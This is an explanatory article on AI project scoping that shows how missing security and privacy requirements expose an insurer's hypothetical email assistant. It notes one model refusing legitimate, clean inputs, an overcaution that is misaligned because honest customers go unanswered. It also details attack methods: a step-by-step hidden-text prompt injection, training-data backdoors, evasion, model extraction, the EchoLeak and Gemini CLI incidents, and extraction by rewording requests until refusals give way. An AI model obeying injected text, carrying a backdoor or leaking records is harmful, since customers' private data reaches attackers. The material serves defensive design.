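# Security and privacy requirements left out of AI project scoping: how the omission exposes systems to manipulation, and what to settle before development

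## What is decided when an AI project is scoped?

Scoping is the stage of an artificial intelligence (AI) project at which the people responsible decide what the system is for, whose data it will draw on, who will use it, what it may do and how they will judge the result. During development, engineers take these decisions as given when they choose methods, connect databases and test the system against the measures in the scope. If the scope does not mention attackers or personal data, no engineer has the task of keeping attackers out or personal data safe, and testers have no reason to notice the gap. The system can then meet all its sponsors' requirements and still be vulnerable to adversarial manipulation, in which someone deliberately shapes its inputs, training data or surroundings so that it works against its owner or users. It can also expose or misuse the personal information it handles.

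Claims staff at a hypothetical insurer spend much of the day on emails that ask the same few things: whether a claim has arrived, which documents are missing, and when the payment is due. The insurer plans an assistant that reads customers' emails and attachments, looks up their policy records and sends replies. It will run on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to interpret and produce language. Engineers call such a system an agent because the model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email or a database.

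The insurer first has to decide whether the assistant will only answer questions about existing claims or also handle new claims and complaints, and who will use it. The users may be claims handlers working from its drafts or customers dealing with it directly. The insurer also has to choose data sources, which will include the policy database and perhaps past correspondence, medical reports and repair invoices. It can rent a model from an outside provider, which then receives the customers' emails, or run one on its own machines. It has to set permissions for what the assistant can access and do, such as whether it may open every policy record or only one at a time, and whether a person checks replies before they go out. Finally, it has to choose the figures it will later use to decide whether to continue the project.

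Choosing a model means accepting decisions that other people have made. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of such a system into 32 stages and places the most consequential choices in the stages of model development: which data to train on, how to align the model (train it towards human preferences and safety constraints) and where to set the limits of its capabilities. An insurer that rents a model inherits most of those choices from its supplier and influences them mainly by choosing which supplier to use.

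### Scoping in the standard process models

The best-known description of how such projects run is the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM), developed by an industry consortium. Chapman, Clinton and colleagues (2000), in *CRISP-DM 1.0*, divide a project into business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, and expect teams to move back and forth between these phases. Scoping corresponds to business understanding, in which analysts determine the business objectives, assess the situation, translate the business goal into a technical one and write a plan. In one of the guide's examples, a retailer wants to sell more to existing catalogue customers, and the analyst turns this into a prediction of how many widgets a customer will buy, given three years of purchases, demographic information and the price. Chapman and colleagues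 warn that analysts who neglect the objectives may spend great effort "producing the right answers to the wrong questions".

Security and privacy have a small place in this phase. Chapman and colleagues list security and legal issues among the requirements to collect, and remind analysts to make sure that they are allowed to use the data. The more detailed user guide covers "security, legal restrictions, privacy, reporting and project schedule" in a single line, with no method for working any of them out, whereas success criteria get definitions, examples and warnings. Their examples of risks include a competitor who gets better results first, a department without funding and data of poor quality, but none involves a person attacking the finished system. That list was defensible in 2000, when a data-mining team could look for patterns in its own company's records and deliver only a report,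 which gave outsiders few ways to attack.

Teams still use CRISP-DM. *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Critical Process Parameters Influencing Product Quality Defects* (2026) applies it in a foundry, where the business understanding phase meant identifying the main quality problems, such as recurring casting defects, and their cost.

*Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020) adapts CRISP-DM to machine learning and adds a phase for monitoring the system in use. It recommends that business staff and data scientists define the scope together and set business, machine-learning and economic success criteria. If a factory's manual quality check has a failure rate of 3%, the business criterion for its automated replacement might be a failure rate below 3%, the machine-learning criterion an accuracy above 97%, and the economic criterion the saving per part. The scope also includes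 requirements from the place where the system will run, and the paper names robustness, scalability, explainability and resource demand. Robustness here means resilience to inconsistent inputs and to failures in the surrounding equipment. The paper first discusses inputs designed to deceive the model under evaluation, after the model has been built. It calls legal constraints essential for any business application but treats them as beyond its scope.

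Batzolis and colleagues compared twelve earlier frameworks for AI lifecycles and AI security. They rated none as having a full set of separate security stages, and five as "partial". But they judged the frameworks by criteria that their own model was designed to meet, and they based that model on literature rather than measurements. The count therefore describes what guidance documents contain, not how projects are carried out.

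Business process diagrams have a similar gap. BPMN, a standard notation for drawing them, has no native way to express a security requirement (*A Hybrid LLM-Based Framework for Automated Security Annotation Generation*, 2026), although researchers have proposed several extensions that add one. Some newer guidance makes security part of scoping. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who do not program, adds a risk and compliance check to the step in which a team formulates its use case, so that the team considers data security and regulatory constraints from the start.

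### Requirements and controls

Suppose the insurer's project team writes a one-sentence scope saying that the assistant will answer 70% of routine claims emails within five minutes. This is a functional requirement, which states what the system must do. A security requirement states what must stay true even when someone tries to make it false. A privacy requirement states what the organisation may and may not do with information about people. All three are requirements because someone can check them. A control is a measure that helps meet a requirement, such as a permission limit, a filter or a log.

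| Kind of statement | Example for the insurer's assistant | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirement | The assistant answers 70% of routine claims emails within five minutes. | Time the replies to a month of emails. |
| Security requirement | No reply contains details of a policy that the sender has no right to see. | Write from an unrelated address and ask for a customer's details. |
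| Privacy requirement | The insurer uses the content of claims emails only to handle claims. | Trace every copy of the emails and record who uses it, and for what. |
| Control | The database tool returns only records that match the sender's verified identity. | Request a record that does not match. |

A team that writes "we will install an email filter" has named a control but not a requirement. No test can show whether the filter is good enough, because nobody has stated what it has to achieve. People confuse requirements and controls often enough that NIST, the US standards institute, listed a clearer relationship between the two among the improvements in the fifth revision of its control catalogue.

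Controls can also fail because they are badly designed. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes vulnerabilities caused by programming bugs from those caused by design flaws, where the planned defences were insufficient. Its examples of design flaws include a default administrator password and reliance on an unreliable learned model for a critical security task. The insurer would make the second mistake if it let the language model judge from an email's tone and content whether the sender is really the customer.

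Security requirements mostly protect one of three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see sensitive information, integrity means that only authorised people can create or change it, and availability means that the system keeps working for those who rely on it. The insurer loses confidentiality when a reply reveals a customer's address to a stranger, integrity when someone manipulates the assistant into changing the bank account for a payout, and availability when a flood of huge attachments delays everyone else's claims. With learned models, availability can fail while every machine is running. The Carnegie Mellon chapter counts it as lost when attackers make a model so inaccurate that it is useless.

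Privacy overlaps with confidentiality but goes beyond it. The US federal standard *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, from 2004, uses a statutory definition of confidentiality that includes "means for protecting personal privacy". That covers the part of privacy that depends on who gets access, but not what people with legitimate access do with the information. Suppose the insurer's pricing department used valid logins to search claims emails for signs of illness, then raised those customers' premiums. The system would still be secure, because no unauthorised person would have seen or altered anything and the service would have run without interruption. But the customers, who wrote in about a claim, would never have agreed to this use of their emails.

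Learned models make the problem worse because they can infer personal information that nobody disclosed. The Carnegie Mellon chapter describes models that predict a customer's pregnancy from purchase data, sometimes before the customer knows. Access rules for the purchase records would not have prevented this, because none of the records contained the sensitive fact. The chapter therefore says privacy depends on deliberately choosing what information to collect and how to use it, as well as on keeping it safe. A team makes those choices about data and purpose, or fails to make them, when it scopes the project.

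### What the insurer has not decided

Read against these distinctions, the one-sentence scope leaves four matters open.

- Who may write to the assistant. Anyone with the address can send an email: customers, garages, lawyers, and people who pretend to be any of these. The team has not decided whether the assistant should treat them differently, or how it would tell them apart.
- What it may read. To answer a question about a missing document, the assistant needs one claim file. A developer in a hurry may give it the whole policy database, medical reports included, and nothing in the scope rules that out. Nor has anyone decided whether it should open every attachment or follow links.
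- What it may do unasked. "Answer" could mean drafting a reply for a claims handler, sending it, or sending it with documents attached to an address that appears only in the incoming email. It could also come to include updating the record when a customer reports a new bank account.
- What it keeps. The insurer may store emails, drafts and logs for a week or for ten years, and may or may not train later models on them. If it rents the model, the provider's storage matters as well.

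Developers will answer all of these questions anyway, because the software cannot run without some setting for each. They will answer them one at a time, probably choosing whatever helps reach the 70%, and the person who signed off the scope may never see the answers.

The success measure is also flawed. If an impostor emails in a customer's name to ask where the payment went and receives a full reply after four minutes, the insurer will count that email towards its target.

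### What differs from ordinary software

The scope of any software project can leave out attackers, but two features of AI systems make that omission harder to fix later by common sense.

The first is that a model's behaviour comes from data. In a conventional claims system, a programmer writes the rule that a payout above a certain sum needs a second signature, and an auditor can find the line of code. Training adjusts a model's many internal values until its outputs fit the examples it receives, and no line of code determines how it will treat a given email. The Carnegie Mellon chapter traces most of the attacks specific to machine learning to this practice of fitting models to data without a clear specification. The model learns an approximation of what its makers wanted, and an attacker can search for places where the approximation is wrong, so the chapter recommends assuming that a model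 is vulnerable and securing the system around it. The project scope therefore has to set the insurer's rules about who may see which record, and those rules have to be enforced outside the model.

An AI project also has more to protect. In *Strengthening Security Throughout the ML/AI Lifecycle*, published in Communications of the ACM, security researcher Alex Vakulov lists the data, the model and the pipeline that trains and retrains the model. Each needs an owner and rules about who may change it.

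The second feature is open-ended input. A web form with a field for a policy number can reject anything except digits. The insurer's assistant has to accept whatever people write, along with their attachments, because that is its purpose. The model also receives the developers' instructions as text, together with the customer's email. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in the input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the owner's. Batzolis and colleagues add that such attackers may be ordinary users with valid credentials who work through the company's own interface, so defences at the network's edge do little against them.

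### Secure by design and privacy by design

Secure by design is one of two established ideas for building in protection from the start of a project. It treats security as a design constraint, alongside cost, performance and ease of use, instead of something to patch in afterwards. Its practitioners assume that attacks will come. They give each user and component only the permissions it needs (least privilege), expose as few functions as possible to outsiders, and plan for detection and recovery. The idea developed within security engineering and is hard to trace to a single document. Microsoft turned it into a procedure in its Security Development Lifecycle, which adds security work to every step of making a product. Ransomware and attacks on software suppliers later made the idea more popular, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued secure-by-design guidance for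 software makers in 2023.

Ann Cavoukian, a privacy regulator in Ontario, Canada, developed privacy by design from a 1995 report on technologies for anonymous transactions, which her office wrote with the Dutch data protection authority and a Dutch research organisation. She published it as a framework of seven principles in 2009, the international assembly of privacy commissioners adopted it in 2010, and European legislators later wrote a version of it into data protection law. Under these principles, systems should prevent privacy violations instead of remedying them, protect people who change no settings, and limit the collection, use and retention of data according to a stated purpose.

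One of Cavoukian's principles is that privacy need not reduce functionality. Security engineers tend to be less optimistic. The Carnegie Mellon chapter expects defences to add complexity and expense and to make systems less convenient, and advises developers to weigh these drawbacks openly and record their decisions. The insurer's case supports the chapter. If a claims handler has to approve every reply, the assistant will probably miss its five-minute target, so the insurer must choose between approving every reply and meeting the target. It can make that choice easily while the target is still in a draft.

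Critics have also found the privacy principles too vague to build from. Researchers at KU Leuven argued that the principles leave engineers with many open questions, and proposed starting from data minimisation, which means collecting and using no more personal data than the purpose needs. Consultations in a European project ten years later found that engineers still had trouble turning legal principles, which are open to interpretation, into unambiguous specifications. Data minimisation at least gives a scoping team a question it can answer, such as which fields the insurer needs to reply to a routine email. Those might be the status of the claim, the list of missing documents and the payment date, but not the medical report.

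## How do attackers exploit a scope that names no attacker?

Many of the settings that help the insurer's assistant answer more emails also help someone who wants to misuse it. The one-sentence scope leaves several gaps, each of which allows a different kind of attack. It has no rule on untrusted input, which is any content that someone outside the project's control could have written or altered. Nobody has decided where the model's data may come from, who would gain from a wrong answer, or how many questions one person may ask.

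### Instructions hidden in the input

Prompt injection is possible because the assistant's language model receives the developers' instructions in the same text as the customer's email, any attachments and the database records. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that nothing inside a language model separates instructions from data.

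His argument rests on a comparison with databases that use the query language SQL. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form, the website pastes it into its own query, and the database runs it. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* recounts such attacks on Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government. Developers can prevent them with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the query with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value for the blank, whatever it contains. A language model has no such blank, and it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, processing the attacker's sentences in the same way as the developers'.

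Developers can label outside text as data, train the model to prioritize its owner's instructions, or screen messages for signs of an attack. David C thinks these measures make an attack harder without creating a real boundary. He is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, likewise says in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that engineers cannot solve the problem once and move on.

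David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program with special permissions that can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The worst outcome is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, so the tools listed in the scope largely determine the possible damage.

This argument is about how models work, not how often attacks succeed. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, collected 43 real attacks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss bugs, and replayed them against five current models with imitation tools. Four models carried out none of the hidden instructions. The fifth, a small and fast one, carried out eight, one of them only in part. These results do not show that choosing a stronger model is enough, because each model faced each attack once, whereas a person who wants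 the insurer's data can send many emails and learn from the replies. Resistance also had a drawback. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, and in 6 runs it returned none even after the researchers had removed the hidden text. A claims assistant that behaved like this would leave some honest customers without a reply.

Against the insurer, an attack could go as follows.

1. A fraudster writes to the claims address about a minor accident and attaches a repair invoice. One paragraph of the file is in white type on a white page, and it addresses the assistant.
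2. The assistant extracts all the text in the file, including that paragraph. A claims handler who opened the file would see an ordinary invoice.
3. The hidden paragraph asks for details of another customer's policy. The database tool supplies them, because a developer gave it access to every record.
4. The assistant puts the details in its reply and sends it to the fraudster within five minutes.

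No component malfunctioned. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send information out. The insurer's assistant has all three because nobody decided that it shouldn't.

A real bank has had a similar weakness. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test by their security firm, Blue41, on the assistant in the app of bunq, an online bank. The tester sends the target €0.02 with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the target later asks for recent transactions, the assistant reads the description along with the other records and delivers a personalised phishing message. The account comes from the firm that found the weakness, which sells protection for AI agents, but it is still a useful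 warning about inputs that nobody thinks of as messages. The insurer has inputs like this too, such as the damage description on a claim form.

### Data that outsiders can alter

The insurer may want the assistant to write like its best claims handlers, so a developer might fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) on five years of claims correspondence. Anyone who can plant text in that correspondence can try to poison the model, changing what it learns. One form of poisoning creates a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears in its input.

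Earlier studies assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on far more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

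Models of every size tested learned from 250 poisoned documents to produce gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model, which had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger followed the request. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so an insurer that tested such a model on ordinary emails would find nothing wrong.

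These results may not carry over to every system. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is a mild harm compared with leaked records. A different backdoor, which switched output from English to German, weakened with further training on clean text. The attacker in the study could also write whole training examples. An outsider who emails the insurer controls only the incoming half of each exchange, because claims handlers write the replies. A contractor who prepares the training data would be closer to the attacker Souly and colleagues assumed.

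Attackers can also poison data that a model only looks up. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies of agent security and describe how one manipulated input can spread. The input changes a decision, the decision changes the agent's memory or an outside record, and the agent later reads that record and acts on it. If the insurer's assistant saves a summary of each email in the claim file, a hidden instruction that arrives on Monday could take effect on Friday and appear to come from the insurer's own database. Evidence on such delayed effects is thin. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that had published code, data or attack prompts, and found that most tested single agents and that long-running attacks had received less attention.

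### Inputs shaped to be misjudged

To answer 70% of routine emails, the assistant first has to separate them from emails that need a claims handler. The insurer could train a small model to do this and judge it by its accuracy on past emails, which nobody wrote to mislead it. An impostor who wants a reply about someone else's payout needs the model to classify the email as routine, and can reword it until the model does. Changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it is called evasion.

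*Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) calculates how an attacker should choose among possible errors when a system makes several decisions in a row. The attacker can force a chosen action with probability α, and otherwise the system acts as it would have anyway. If the system would have taken that action with probability p, the attack raises the probability to α + (1 − α)p. Suppose the insurer's sorter already puts 30% of impostors' emails among the routine ones, and careful wording can force that result one time in five. The share sorted as routine then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%.

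One paper's main example is a self-driving car that an attacker wants to stop. The attacker can first push the car towards braking or parking. The better choice depends on how easily the attacker can fool the sensors the car uses while braking or parking, even though the car is not using them yet. A team that tests each model separately can therefore miss the easiest way to attack the whole system. The paper describes work in progress, and its probabilities are assumed, not measured on a real car.

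When the insurer scopes the assistant, it can list who would gain from each error. An impostor gains when the sorter treats a suspicious email as routine, and a dishonest garage gains if a later version accepts an inflated estimate. Testers then know which errors to look for.

### Unlimited questions

An attacker who can put unlimited questions to a model can train a copy on its answers, which is called model extraction. Baek and colleagues count it among the extensively studied threats to stand-alone language models. If the insurer rents its language model, a copy mainly harms the supplier, but attackers could also copy the insurer's own sorting model and expose its assistant's written instructions. The Record reports that attackers have already used prompt injection to uncover the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing search assistant. Repeated questions may also reveal personal records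 from a model's training data.

A copy of the sorting model makes other attacks easier. David C expects attackers to need several tries before an attack works, and he advises owners to log failed tool calls because these may reveal an attack early. But someone with a copy can practise on it in private and send the insurer only the email that works.

| Decision missing from the scope | Attack it permits | Harm in the insurer's case |
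|---|---|---|
| Which outside text may influence the assistant's actions | Prompt injection | A stranger receives another customer's policy details. |
| Who may write or change the data that the model learns from or looks up | Poisoning | The assistant works normally until a trigger phrase arrives, then breaks its rules. |
| Who gains from which wrong output | Evasion | Impostors' emails receive automatic replies. |
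| How many questions one sender may ask | Model extraction | An outsider copies the sorting model and rehearses attacks on the copy. |

### When is scoping to blame?

Public incident reports usually describe the flaw and its repair, but seldom the contents of the project's scoping document. Outsiders can still ask whether one checkable sentence in that document, written before development, would have blocked the attack. If so, and the system shows no trace of such a rule, the scope probably omitted it. If the owner clearly had the rule but its controls failed to enforce it, the fault lies in the implementation, and more careful scoping would probably have changed little. Because anyone can write the missing sentence after an attack, it is fair to blame the scope only if people in the field already knew about that type of attack when the team made its decisions.

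EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented case. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they have permission to read. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that a single email from outside could make it leak that material. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The email contained instructions written as an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents, then added an image to its answer with confidential details in the image's web address. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

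Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, the changes included removing certain links and images from incoming external content and, reportedly, an option to limit Copilot's use of outside messages. The vulnerability's public record at GCVE (2025) lists no exploitation. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

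Aim Security called the flaw an "LLM scope violation", where "scope" means the data a model may use on someone's behalf, not the scope of a project. Microsoft had planned for attackers, with a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule that blocked images from unapproved sites. The researchers got past all three, which points to poor implementation. They got past the image rule by routing the request through an approved Microsoft address.

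The type of attack was also public knowledge. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak from the same product, fixed by Microsoft in July 2024, that also began with a malicious email. Willison had seen similar attacks in a dozen products. Keeping outside emails out of any prompt that contains internal documents would have blocked the attack. Reddy and Gujral recommend this kind of separation, though they accept that it makes the assistant less useful. Whether to accept that loss is a scoping decision, and Microsoft may well have made it knowingly. EchoLeak therefore only partly supports the argument that omissions in scoping expose systems to attack.

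A 2026 attack on Google's Gemini CLI project fits the omission explanation better. The project develops a command-line assistant in public on GitHub and uses an AI agent to spot duplicate bug reports. In July someone filed a plausible report containing a comment that GitHub hides from readers but that an agent receives when it reads the raw text. Nakibly and Babo found that the comment addressed the agent by its role and told it to use its command-line tool to copy the project's access token, a credential for acting on the project, to a place where a later step might expose it. They do not report whether the live agent obeyed, and none of the five models in their replay carried out this instruction. The hidden text was still in place on 10 November.

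An agent that looks for duplicates needs to read reports and label them. A requirement that any agent reading outsiders' text have no credentials or command-line access would have left this attacker with nothing to steal, and Nakibly and Babo recommend much the same. By April 2026, security researchers had already published demonstrations of credential theft from several coding agents, including Gemini CLI, using only titles and comments. But the project may have limited the agent's command-line tool in ways that would have stopped the attack anyway, so this verdict is provisional.

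Microsoft's Tay is a much older case. The company released the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 and designed it to learn from the people it talked to. Within a day, users had worked together to make it post racist and abusive messages in Microsoft's name, partly by exploiting a function that repeated whatever they dictated. A rule against publishing text that users dictate would have blocked that part of the attack. Microsoft took Tay offline, and its next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided political subjects. In his apology, the Microsoft executive Peter Lee made the unusual admission that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

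In both Microsoft cases, the team had given some thought to attackers. Published incidents mostly concern large companies with security staff and a way for outside researchers to report flaws. A smaller firm with a scope like the insurer's may never learn of an attack, and has little reason to announce one.

### How often do attacks occur?

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports about 15,300 confirmed cases of prompt injection, found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected machines. Many had aims other than theft. Roughly 4,000 tried to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 tried to identify automated visitors, and 1,500 tried to improve someone's reputation. In tests on 13 models, compliance with the injected instructions was at most 8%, among smaller models that received pages as plain text, and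 fell to about 1% or less when the pages kept their structure. The search relied on known phrases, so it will have missed attacks in unfamiliar wording.

Google scanned several versions of a public web archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most were crude and looked like experiments or pranks by individual website authors. The archive leaves out most social media.

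Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub and found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to use the agent for another purpose, and 8 tried to falsify its decisions. More than half targeted an agent that the project itself ran, and nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, so those attackers had studied its published configuration. The researchers counted only hidden text, so their figure is a lower bound. They checked every candidate by hand. Of the 1,019 items their AI classifier had labelled as attacks, only 32 were attacks.

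These surveys cover public pages, but the insurer's assistant reads a private inbox. In the closest evidence, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as a message for the human reader. This confirms that such emails exist but doesn't show how common they are. At the GitHub rate, an insurer that gets a million emails a year would receive one attack about every three years. That estimate is probably too low, because an email that persuades an insurer to pay out or disclose a customer's records is worth money, and attackers on GitHub already choose their targets with some care.

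## How does personal data leak when privacy was not scoped?

The fraudster with the doctored invoice tricked the assistant into fetching another customer's record, but personal data can also leak without any trick. A model may repeat text from its training data, or an ordinary question may bring up a document that the person asking has no right to read. An insurer can also wrong its customers without any record leaving the company, as with the pricing department's searches. These problems arise from decisions about data that the one-sentence scope leaves to developers.

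### What a model keeps of its training data

Suppose the insurer does fine-tune its model on five years of claims correspondence. Training on each letter adjusts the parameters slightly to make that letter's wording more likely. Over many letters, the model mostly learns general habits, such as how to ask politely for a missing form. It can also become likely to reproduce a particular letter almost word for word, including the claimant's name and diagnosis. This is memorisation, in which a model retains particular training records in a form that someone can extract.

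*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) includes a definition that separates memorisation from good guessing. It compares many models trained on random selections of the letters, so that some have seen a given letter and others have not. The letter's counterfactual memorisation is the average difference in how well the two groups predict it. Any decent model can complete a stock apology, so the apology adds almost nothing to the difference. If only the models that saw the letter can complete the claimant's phone number, they have memorised it.

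Training so many models is too expensive for routine use, so researchers usually run a simpler test. They take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, and their output matched 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel in long, nearly verbatim passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent many versions of the request with scrambled letters and word order until one worked. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter,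 having produced 4.0%.

Customer letters are probably harder to extract than books. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that earlier research had found heavily memorised in another model, and most of their experiments on eleven books in copyright recovered 10% or less. A famous novel also appears on the web in many copies and quotations, whereas a claimant's letter may exist only once. Still, the safeguards on two of the four models did not block a plain request, and the method still worked on some of the systems three months after the researchers had warned the companies. An insurer should therefore not rely on its supplier's safeguards to withhold what the model has memorised from claims letters.

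A team testing its own model for memorisation needs a comparison group. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that capable models can reproduce text simply because the prompt contains it, and do so at essentially the same rate for text from outside their training data. The insurer could write a few hundred invented claims letters, keep them out of training, and run the same test on real and invented letters. Only a higher score on the real letters would be evidence of memorisation. *Security and Privacy* recommends writing down what must not be extractable as a confidentiality requirement, for example that nobody can extract violent images from a content filter's training data. It adds that some security properties may not be realistic.

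An attacker can sometimes learn private information without extracting the letter's text. If the insurer trains a model only on disputed injury claims, anyone who learns that a particular woman's letter was in the training data also learns that she disputed an injury claim. Working out from the model's behaviour whether the letter was in the training data is called membership inference. The attacker starts with the letter, or a good guess at its wording.

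1. The attacker trains several reference models on similar text, some with the letter and some without it.
2. The attacker measures how well each reference model predicts the letter.
3. The attacker measures how well the insurer's model predicts it, and sees which group the result resembles.

The reference models help distinguish memorised text from text that is easy for every model to predict. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that a text suggests memorisation when the target model assigns it high probability but a reference model does not.

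Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test a strong version of this attack. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training text above a random text from outside, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It rose when a model was trained on the same text repeatedly, and in one model with 140 million parameters it went from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. That should worry the insurer, because fine-tuning often means several passes over a small collection.

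The largest models in the study had about a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models. The main attack used 128 reference models, and few outsiders could afford to train that many at commercial size. That expense may not protect anyone for long, because *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference* describes a method that doesn't require training reference models.

An attacker may be able to identify a text as training data without being able to extract it. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked highest, 713 came from the training data, but the researchers could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. If a model produces a text with probability *q* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For the most exposed of these texts, *q* was about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts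 for a 90% chance of seeing it, and would have about a 1% chance with 1,000 attempts. A limit on questions per sender therefore protects weakly memorised letters too, though it does little for a letter that the model repeats at the first request.

Model inversion recovers facts about people rather than text. Suppose the insurer trains a small model to predict payouts from a claimant's age, occupation and medical condition. A colleague of one claimant knows her age, her job and the amount she received, but not her condition. He enters her age and job with each possible condition and picks the one whose predicted payout is closest to the real one, giving more weight to common conditions. Exact figures or confidence scores make this easier, and broad categories make it harder. The attack can also work on claimants whose records were not in the training data, because the model has learned a general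 link between conditions and payouts, so preventing memorisation would not protect them. The insurer has to decide whether it needs such a prediction and who may request one.

### Why a trained model cannot check who is asking

In a claims database, each record can carry a list of the people who may open it, and the database checks that list at every request. A model trained on the letters has no such list. All the letters adjusted the same parameters, which the model uses for every reply, and nothing in them shows which letter contributed what. The software around the model therefore cannot find the part of a reply that comes from a medical report and withhold it from one user but not another.

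Output filters have the same limitation, as Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft. A filter can detect what looks like a bank account number, but not whether a paraphrased remark comes from a document that the user isn't allowed to read. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that a person should be allowed to use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training data.

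A model may therefore train only on data that all of its users may read. If forty claims handlers can open repair invoices but only five of them can also open medical reports, a model for all forty may train only on the invoices, and a model trained on both may serve only those five. Customers may not read each other's files, so a model they use directly can train only on documents open to all of them, such as the policy terms.

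Finding the combination of users and documents with the widest coverage is a hard computational problem in a large company. Bhatt and colleagues describe a shortcut, which Microsoft's Copilot Tuning uses in an early form. The shortcut takes each distinct permission list, collects the documents that everyone on the list may read, adds any other users who may read all of them, and picks the largest resulting combination.

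The rule, on which Microsoft has built a product, is strict because it treats everything in the training data as disclosed. Experiments by Hayes and colleagues suggest that an outsider would fail to extract most of that data, but they used text from the public web that a model was trained on only once, and a low average extraction rate does not rule out the disclosure of a particular letter. Bhatt and colleagues also count disclosures that extraction tests miss because nothing is copied exactly, such as a paraphrase of a confidential policy. The insurer has good reason to follow the rule for medical reports, where a single disclosure would be serious. For repair invoices, it might reasonably accept a small risk, provided that it has measured that risk.

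The alternative is to leave the records in the database and have the assistant look them up when a question arrives, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Each record keeps its permission list, and the insurer can correct or delete the record at any time. But Bhatt and colleagues say that fine-tuning embeds specialist knowledge more effectively than retrieval and lowers running costs because the model processes less text for each question. So a developer trying to meet the 70% target has good reasons to train on everything.

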